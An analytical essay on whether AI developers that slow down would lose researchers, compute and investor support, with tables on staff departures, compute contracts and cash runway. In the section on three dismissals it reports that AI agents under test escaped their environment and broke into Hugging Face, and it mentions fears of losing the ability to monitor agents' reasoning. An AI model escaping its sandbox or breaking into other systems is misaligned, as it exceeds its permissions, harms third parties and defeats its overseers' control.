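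Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He also said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise the company, which is a clear example of a compensating differential. OpenAI later dropped the condition that would have cost him the shares. Transformer also found that Kokotajlo, Leike and two others in the group apparently had not signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. The few employees who did not sign therefore included several who soon left over safety or lost their jobs.

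| Person | How they left | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic's other founders | Left OpenAI, around the end of 2020 | Founded a rival |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, April 2024 | Non-profit (AI Futures Project) |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Left OpenAI, April 2024 | Non-profit (Institute for Law & AI) |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissed by OpenAI, April 2024 | Started an investment fund |
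| Jan Leike | Left OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left OpenAI, May 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| John Schulman | Left OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines |
| Jacob Coxon | Left OpenAI in 2026, then Anthropic that September | Anthropic, then out of the industry |
| David Robinson | Left OpenAI, around the start of October 2026 | No new employer reported at the time |
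| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Dismissed by OpenAI, around the start of October 2026 | No new employer reported at the time |

Leike, Schulman and Coxon all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as the sorting claim predicts, but only Leike stayed. Some people have also gone into government, though none of those in the table have. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, left in 2021 to start a non-profit and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

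The table lists only people who made the news, so it misses any researcher who quietly moves to Anthropic because it seems more careful. The Superalignment team, which was devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, gives a slightly fairer sample. It published its first main results in December 2023, in a paper with twelve authors. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces an open letter's list of signatories, which shows where some of them worked in July 2026. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner were at Anthropic, while Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar were still at OpenAI, even though it had closed the team.

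### The departures of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved to Anthropic in 2026 partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. That move fits the claim that safety-minded researchers go to cautious developers. But he resigned on 8 September that year, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". SDP Noticias' *Jacob Coxon renuncia a Anthropic y deja la industria* (2026) reports that he left the industry altogether.

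Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Coxon found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AGI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In posts reproduced by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to reach AGI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

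A company that slows down alone might keep someone like Coxon. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run, and pretraining was his field. But he was asking for an agreement among developers, so a six-week delay by one of them might not have satisfied him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Departures like Coxon's had been rare at Anthropic. Reporter.gr describes his resignation as one of the first over safety, and mentions a safety researcher who had left earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

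David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage.

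Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's response that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused the training of its most capable models in late September, about when Robinson resigned. He left anyway because he objected to a culture that he thought relied on fixing problems as they arose. A brief pause after an accident is consistent with such a culture. A developer that hopes to keep its safety staff by slowing down may have to convince them that it would have slowed down even without an accident.

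### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had helped investigate a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside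 safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes all three accounts. In a joint letter, the researchers said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

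OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors, and it agreed with the researchers that developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models. Financial Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

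OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Reporter.gr notes that all three had published posts in September urging AI companies to slow down or pointing out safety risks, but this doesn't prove the posts were the reason. In April 2024 OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers with ties to its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Safety researchers may be more exposed to such accusations than their colleagues because their work often involves people outside the company.

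A dismissal may affect where other researchers go, though it is not evidence about where researchers prefer to work. If OpenAI's safety staff believe Korbak, some will presumably look for an employer they trust more. The episode also shows that a developer can pause its training and lose safety researchers in the same few weeks.

### The employees' letter

Far more people have signed a letter about slowing down than have changed jobs over it. The largest such letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, launched on 28 July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, with 1,134 signatories. akrolsmir counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from other companies. The Anthropic signatories are about a tenth of the company's staff. thezvi gives a later total of 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the number has since passed 1,300.

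The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

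Most of them risked very little by signing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios reported that OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and that Altman said it had helped shape the wording. Employees take almost no risk when they sign something their chief executive supports. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously.

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an earlier, riskier letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public. Six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. The growth from 13 signatories to more than a thousand probably reflects more concern about AI, but it also happened because the later letter made a milder request and had the employers' approval.

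Seventy of the 2026 signatories left public comments, which vary widely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a person would welcome a pause by their own employer, and even weaker evidence that they would join a developer that had paused.

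Joel Pobar signed as a Meta employee, after Meta hired him away from Anthropic during its 2025 recruiting campaign. He may have moved for reasons unrelated to safety, and he may have changed his mind since. But someone can evidently support the option of slowing down and still leave Anthropic for a company that is trying to catch up.

Employees who admire a rival's restraint may also try to bring it to their own company. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms early in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse too, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Such pressure could help a developer that slows down if it persuaded rivals to do the same, but it would not bring that developer any new staff.

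### Safety staff and capability staff

Discussions of whether safety-minded researchers go to cautious developers often treat safety staff and capability staff as one group. Safety staff work on controlling AI models, testing them for dangerous abilities and monitoring what they do. Capability staff make the models more capable through pretraining, reinforcement learning and the engineering that keeps huge clusters of chips running. People who worry about the risks work in both groups. Coxon worked on pretraining, and Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic. Joseph signed the July letter because he thought it prudent to be able to slow down.

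A developer that slows down needs capability staff who share its concerns or are at least willing to wait. If only safety staff admired the pause, the developer could attract many of them and still lose the people it needs for its next model. Most of the people who have publicly left over safety in recent years were safety or policy researchers. We know much less about what capability staff, who are more numerous, would do.

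Safety and capabilities work overlap, so the distinction between them is not sharp. Izmailov had moved from Superalignment to work on reasoning, a capability, before OpenAI dismissed him, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Anthropic has been moving people from its training teams to safety. Both moves suggest that good researchers can change fields fairly quickly. Someone who has kept a frontier training run going for months is harder to replace, because only a few companies give people that experience.

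A developer might not notice the loss of engineers at first, because it would have plenty of safety work to do during the pause and new arrivals from rivals could help with it. The missing engineers would matter when it started training again, perhaps with a less experienced team. A six-month pause could then set it back by more than six months, even if it had hired one safety researcher for every engineer who left.

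Sorting could also change the companies that safety-minded people leave, because someone who moves from OpenAI to a more cautious developer can no longer argue for caution inside OpenAI. Hubinger and the former Superalignment members who stayed at OpenAI may have thought they could do more good where they were. If enough safety-minded people think that way, a developer that slows down will get few applications from its many supporters at rival companies.

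## Compute contracts that must be paid during a pause

A developer's take-or-pay contracts require it to keep paying for chips it no longer uses during a pause, whereas it stops paying engineers who resign. If the slowdown also reduces sales, the developer has to make up the lost revenue with savings or money from investors.

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. If it trains less and so uses less, it must still pay Amazon the shortfall under a "true-up" clause, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic can end the contract only if Amazon commits a material breach.

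Such a minimum need not cost Anthropic much in a short pause. If it applies to the whole term rather than to each year, the company can use less compute for six weeks and more later. Six weeks is about 1% of a ten-year contract, but two years is a fifth of it, and the company might never make up that much unused compute.

### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

The table shows Anthropic's largest compute agreements. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times before its shares began trading. Most of the sums come from the 2 November amendment, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and some of the terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

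| Supplier | Sum | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161 billion | five-year leases | Only after a default |
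| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | 2033 | Terms not reported |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 2034 | Terms not reported |

Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. The Broadcom leases are for tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, which Broadcom produces and helps design.

Published totals for Anthropic's compute contracts range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion, because reporters counted different things and Anthropic kept signing new ones. The SpaceX ceiling alone rose from $84.5 billion in a confidential September draft to $120.5 billion in the November amendment.

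- About $417 billion covers agreements with compute providers that begin in 2026 or 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, adds a further $125–150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028–2031.
- About $450 billion is the Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) puts cloud and other computing commitments together at over $600 billion. The difference is about the size of the Broadcom leases, so the $450 billion apparently leaves them out.
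- At least $518 billion is what Anthropic's September draft said it would spend with six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic said it could not cancel about 80% of this or had to pay it regardless of use. The first four partners' contracts add up to almost exactly that share.
- About $800 billion is the most that all the contracts in the October prospectus could cost. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, give a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that sum as a fixed liability, because it mixes firm commitments with possible spending.
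- $900.9 billion is Anthropic's own total, from its 10 November amendment, for purchase commitments and leases.

Infobae reports that when Anthropic's own total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion of it was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, sites and permits. That portion presumably includes the SpaceX deal. The total leaves out $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed sums, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

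During a pause, the payments a developer owes in the next year or two matter more than the total it owes by 2045. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders must rely on its announcements. By October 2025 it had announced a five-year, $300 billion partnership with the cloud company Oracle, as well as deals for ten gigawatts of computing power with Nvidia and six with AMD, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). The Oracle deal would average $60 billion a year, which is not much less than Anthropic owes all its suppliers in the coming year and more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, though OpenAI's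 revenue has grown since. OpenAI shares the cost of some of its data centres with partners such as the investment company SoftBank, and the announced sums may not all be binding. On these figures, OpenAI is probably no better able than Anthropic to pay for idle chips, but outsiders cannot tell how long it could do so.

### How long the cash would last

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, $131.7 billion in all. It had about the same amount at the end of September. Suppose it stops training new models on 1 October 2026 and keeps every contract.

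Its compute payments average $5.9 billion a month in the first year and $9.8 billion a month from October 2027 to the end of 2030. These averages are a simplification, since payments probably rise gradually as suppliers deliver new capacity.

The company must also pay salaries, partners' fees and other costs, which came to about $1.9 billion a month in the third quarter. This estimate uses the quarter's revenue and operating loss from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and compute costs calculated from the nine-month figures in *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026). It excludes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, but is probably still too high because it includes pay in shares.

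Revenue in the third quarter was $5.65 billion a month. The table covers cases in which it stays at that level, halves immediately or stops. The last column adds the $79.4 billion that Anthropic was due to receive from its November share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

| Revenue during the pause | $131.7 billion lasts | With the share sale |
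|---|---|---|
| Stays at $5.65 billion a month | about 30 months | about 43 months |
| Halves at once | about 20 months | about 29 months |
| Stops entirely | about 15 months | about 22 months |

If revenue halves, for example, the company pays out $7.8 billion a month and takes in $2.8 billion. After a year it has about $72 billion left. Its payments then rise, so it loses nearly $9 billion a month and runs out of money about eight months later.

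So compute bills alone would not force Anthropic to end a pause of six weeks, or even six months, which gives it more room than the flight argument suggests. But even a pause that only stopped the company's growth would eventually ruin it, because it signed these contracts expecting to grow. In the first year, Anthropic needs about 38% more revenue than in the third quarter to cover its costs without touching its savings, and about twice as much after that.

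Amodei said in a December 2025 interview, according to EconoTimes, that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Anthropic has signed many of its largest contracts since then. Its customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June customers were committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

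The table leaves out some money that Anthropic could raise from its suppliers. Under a March agreement, it can pay Broadcom for leased chips with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. These sources would therefore become more expensive or unavailable in the kind of pause where Anthropic most needed them.

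A company would also be in serious trouble long before it ran out of money, because banks could withdraw credit and suppliers could ask for security. The months in the table are better read as upper limits for a company that nobody will lend to or invest in.

### Ways to reduce the bill

The easiest saving during a pause is to use idle training chips for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. The company runs all its compute as one shared pool and reported that customers wanted more than it could supply.

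Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. If it paused training, Anthropic could let some of the short-term contracts lapse and use its own idle chips to serve customers. Saving a fifth of that spending would have turned the quarter's $567 million operating loss into a profit. A short pause could therefore improve Anthropic's finances for a while.

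But inference can't use all of the training capacity. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent serving customers. At that rate, it would have to increase its sales by about $4 billion, or a quarter, to fill a tenth of its training and research capacity with paying customers. It could find more customers by lowering prices, but each would bring in less.

This option fails if customers are leaving, because the developer then has idle inference chips as well as idle training chips. It would also fail if the developer paused because its current models were dangerous and had to stop selling them.

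A developer could instead rent its spare capacity to others. SpaceX already sells Anthropic some of the capacity at its Colossus II data centre, where it is training the next Grok model, and at an older site, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). But SpaceX owns its chips, whereas Anthropic rents most of its computing power and would probably need its suppliers' consent to sublet it. TPUs would also be harder to rent out than Nvidia's chips. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that fewer customers are set up to use them, according to UA.News. The customers most willing to pay for a large training cluster are other AI developers, so a company that paused for safety would be helping its rivals train their models.

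Developers can renegotiate compute contracts most easily while chips are scarce. Amazon has good reason to release Anthropic from part of its commitment if another customer will pay more than Anthropic's contract price, but it will want to hold Anthropic to the contract if chips are plentiful. A developer that paused alone could therefore give up some of its compute fairly easily, though often to a rival. If all the leading developers stopped training together, none would gain chips at another's expense, but each would find it harder to get out of its contracts.

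Broadcom might agree to later payments for a different reason, which is that it has guaranteed part of the debt on Anthropic's equipment. In October a group of lenders agreed to finance $63 billion of chips and network equipment for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment has to be sold, Broadcom must make up any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the debt. If Anthropic still owed $50 billion and the equipment sold for $30 billion, for example, Broadcom would have to pay $6.25 billion. Its liability could be as high as about $43 billion. Waiting a few months for its money would often cost Broadcom less than covering the gap.

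Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX deal, but only from March 2027. Under the original agreement, announced in May, it promised to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since expanded the deal, which now delays that exit until March. That is too late to help with its current training delay, which is due to end in January. In a longer pause, this would be the company's most valuable exit, because the agreement could cost up to $120.5 billion by the end of 2029.

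Leaving a compute provider also costs money. PitchBook (2026) estimated in the spring that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. A company that had stopped training might not need to replace the capacity at once, so it would pay less. To resume training, though, it would have to find new chips, perhaps at short-term prices.

### Whether suppliers would move capacity to rivals

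As long as a paused developer pays its bills, its contracts largely prevent its compute from going to competitors that keep racing. Amazon has committed its Rainier data centre campus to Anthropic's models, and Broadcom can't cancel Anthropic's chip leases unless Anthropic defaults. Take-or-pay terms, which require a developer to pay for compute whether or not it uses it, make a pause expensive but help the developer keep its chips.

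SpaceX is the main exception. The May agreement let SpaceX leave on 90 days' notice too, and PitchBook points out that SpaceX competes directly with Anthropic. If Anthropic paused, SpaceX could take the chips back and use them for Grok, but it would give up a very large rent and might not quickly find another tenant of that size. Losing the chips would do Anthropic little harm during the pause, but Anthropic would have less capacity when it resumed training.

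Google's interests are less clear. Its cloud contract with Anthropic is worth about $16.5 billion a year on average, but a 17% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Google at least as much, based on the value of its stake in November. Google also earns money by reselling Claude. Mint reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Google would therefore lose a lot if it pushed Anthropic into default.

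Google might still be glad to see Anthropic fall behind a little. It could use spare TPUs for Gemini straight away, while Anthropic went on paying its minimum. CNA reports that Anthropic warned investors that the incentives of the three companies supplying its compute "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Anthropic also complained in its prospectus that they increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to sell it all the capacity it wants. They held back capacity while Anthropic was growing fast and paying on time, so they don't need a pause to put their own models first.

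Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they can't vote to end a pause. They have more influence through loans and decisions about who gets the next data centre. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said just before the listing that Amazon planned to hold its Anthropic shares for a long time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. That suggests Amazon would be patient with a short delay, but it doesn't show whether Amazon would reserve new chips for Anthropic if OpenAI offered to take them immediately.

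Rivals are therefore more likely to gain capacity that Anthropic has not yet booked than capacity it already has. Suppliers are allocating chips for 2028 and later, and demand exceeds supply, so another buyer will take whatever Anthropic declines. A paused developer can keep its place by ordering as much as before, but paying for those orders then requires even more of the growth that the pause has put at risk.

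## What investors can do to a developer that slows down

A developer with enough cash can pay for idle chips through a pause without raising more money, but its investors can still penalize it for pausing. They can refuse to invest more later, sell their shares, vote out the directors, or sue. Heavy selling also lowers the value of employees' shares, which gives them less reason to stay.

| Means of pressure | Who can use it | How quickly it works |
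|---|---|---|
| Refusing new money | Any fund, bank or supplier the developer asks | When the developer next needs cash, in weeks or in years |
| Selling shares | Holders of listed shares; holders of private shares need a buyer and usually the company's consent | Seconds on a stock exchange, weeks or months in private |
| Voting | Whoever controls the board: Anthropic's founders and trust, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Weeks to a year |
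| Suing | Shareholders who meet a legal threshold | Usually years |
| Lowering the value of staff shares | No single investor; it takes many sellers | At once on paper, though people may take months to resign |

### New money and share prices

When an investor sells Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, another investor buys them, and the company's cash does not change. A lower share price hurts the company later, when it wants to raise money. At the November offer price of $83, Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million new shares to raise $50 billion, or 4.5% of the roughly 13 billion outstanding. At half that price it would have to issue twice as many, so its existing owners would give up about twice as much of the company.

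Many of Anthropic's early backers can't sell all their shares yet. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, a report by the German site Aktiencheck, up to 303 million of these shares become tradable on 15 December, another 303 million on 5 January, and up to 353 million on each of two later dates. The first two dates fall before Anthropic's six-week training delay is due to end, so early backers who dislike the delay can sell more of their shares before then.

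Investors can apply more pressure by refusing new money, because each can do it without votes, a lawsuit or the agreement of other investors. How soon this hurts the developer depends on how much cash it has. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and spent very little of it, as thezvi points out.

Anthropic then raised $119.5 billion in November, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). This includes extra shares sold to the banks that ran the offering and a $26 billion private sale to technology companies. The earlier estimate of how long Anthropic could pay for idle chips counted only $79.4 billion of it. The rest, up to $38 billion, would cover about four more months of that cost if revenue halved.

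OpenAI depends on investors much more. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNBC figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. The $15 billion OpenAI raised that autumn would cover losses at that rate for about four months, although it also has whatever remains of the $122 billion it raised in March.

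Some large investors own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Nvidia and Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, both took part in Anthropic's private sale. An investor in both companies loses less when customers move from one to the other, so it has less reason to punish a pause at either. But Nvidia also sells AI chips, so it would lose sales if both companies slowed down.

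A falling share price affects staff at once, but it is a noisy signal. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, 34% below their opening price. This was six days after the listing and before the company had announced its training delay. If a fall of that size lasted, the researcher in the earlier example would gain financially by leaving. But the shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, so anyone who had resigned over the first week's fall would have missed the recovery.

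Investors can also put pressure on Anthropic's founders without winning a vote, because the founders lose money when the share price falls. Each of the seven holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost each founder about $2 billion.

### Who controls Anthropic

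The investors who bought shares in Anthropic's listing got few ways to overrule its managers. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

- Class A shares are the ones the public can buy. They carry one vote each and together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters.
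- Class F is a single share with the other 50.1%. The founders hold it through a company in which each of them has one vote.
- Class T is a single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors.
- Class N shares are like Class A shares but have no votes. Strategic partners hold most of them, including Google and Amazon.
- Class E shares give employees other than the founders a vote on a few special matters.

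The founders keep 50.1% no matter how many new shares the company sells. Even if every other shareholder wanted to end a pause, they could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. The trustees choose most of the board, and Anthropic describes them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as independent and "financially disinterested". An activist fund, which buys shares to change how a company is run, would have almost no way to take control.

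The arrangement protects the founders' choices, cautious or not. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. If the trustees wanted a longer pause and the founders did not, the trustees might lose. Employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so they may be less concerned about their own wealth when they vote, but their charities also gain when the share price rises.

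Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic put this on the first page of its prospectus, so buyers knew that its decisions might cost them money. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, Hindustan Times reports. He also said that the company aimed to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

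Voting control does not guarantee buyers for the next issue of shares. In November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC paid the same $83 a share as the public in the $26 billion private sale, and ABC Color's *Anthropic cae un 6,54 %* (2026) reports that they received shares without votes. Investors will evidently give up votes in a company they expect to grow, but they might ask for more control if it sought more money during a long pause.

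### Who controls OpenAI

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation. The Foundation controls the corporation through its right to appoint and remove directors. At the time, the Foundation owned about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later share sales have presumably reduced these percentages, but the Foundation keeps its right to choose the board.

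A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the directors of the business would consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. On paper, this protects a slowdown better than Anthropic's rules do, because Anthropic's directors must weigh those interests against safety.

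But OpenAI loses money much faster, so its directors have more reason to worry about the next funding round, whatever the rules allow them to consider. The board that fired Sam Altman in 2023 also had the legal authority to do so, but it agreed to reinstate him within five days.

### Lawsuits

Shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit over a slowdown. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely overturn a business decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. A public benefit corporation's directors have further protection when they balance profit against other interests. They meet their duty if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision.

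Almost any large investor in Anthropic could bring such a case. Shareholders in a listed Delaware company can sue over how directors balanced these interests if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A suit could take up managers' time and force the company to hand over internal documents, even if the shareholders had little chance of winning.

Investors can also sue a company that misled them. Anthropic's long list of warnings helps protect it from such a suit if it slows down, since shareholders could hardly claim to be surprised when it kept its promise to go slowly. The same promise could count against Anthropic if it rushed out a model and an accident followed.

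Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the suit succeeds, moving too fast could become a bigger legal risk than moving too slowly, which would weaken the argument that investors will leave a developer that slows down.

### Why OpenAI raised less than it wanted

Reports of OpenAI's autumn funding round appeared soon after it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 6 November investors had paid in about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI hoped for up to $20 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. On 12 November CNBC put the total at $15 billion, half the minimum OpenAI had first sought. It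 is not publicly clear whether OpenAI raised more.

The timing suggests that this was not a penalty for slowing down. Bloomberg reported the $1.4 trillion target at the end of September, when the pause and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were already public. OpenAI evidently thought it could get that price despite both.

OpenAI cut its target later, during a sharp fall in technology shares and just after Google, Amazon and Intel had published weak results. Inc. Russia, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some large investors were lukewarm because they feared an AI bubble, and that OpenAI planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals instead. Bloomberg also cited worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. Neither account mentions OpenAI's pauses, and the slowdown investors feared was one across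 the whole industry.

In the same weeks, the valuation prospective buyers were discussing for Anthropic fell from $1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion by early November, a drop of 13–20%. OpenAI's price was 11% below its target. If OpenAI's pauses had greatly worried investors, its valuation should have fallen further than Anthropic's. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had also paused some training by then, though it had not yet delayed its next model.

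Slower growth is a better explanation for the weak demand in October than for the result in November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, second quarter | about 18% | about 145% |
| Revenue growth, third quarter | about 50% | 47% |
| Third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $10.9 billion, before staff shares | $0.6 billion |
| Valuation in November | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
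| Valuation divided by run rate | about 31 | about 22 |

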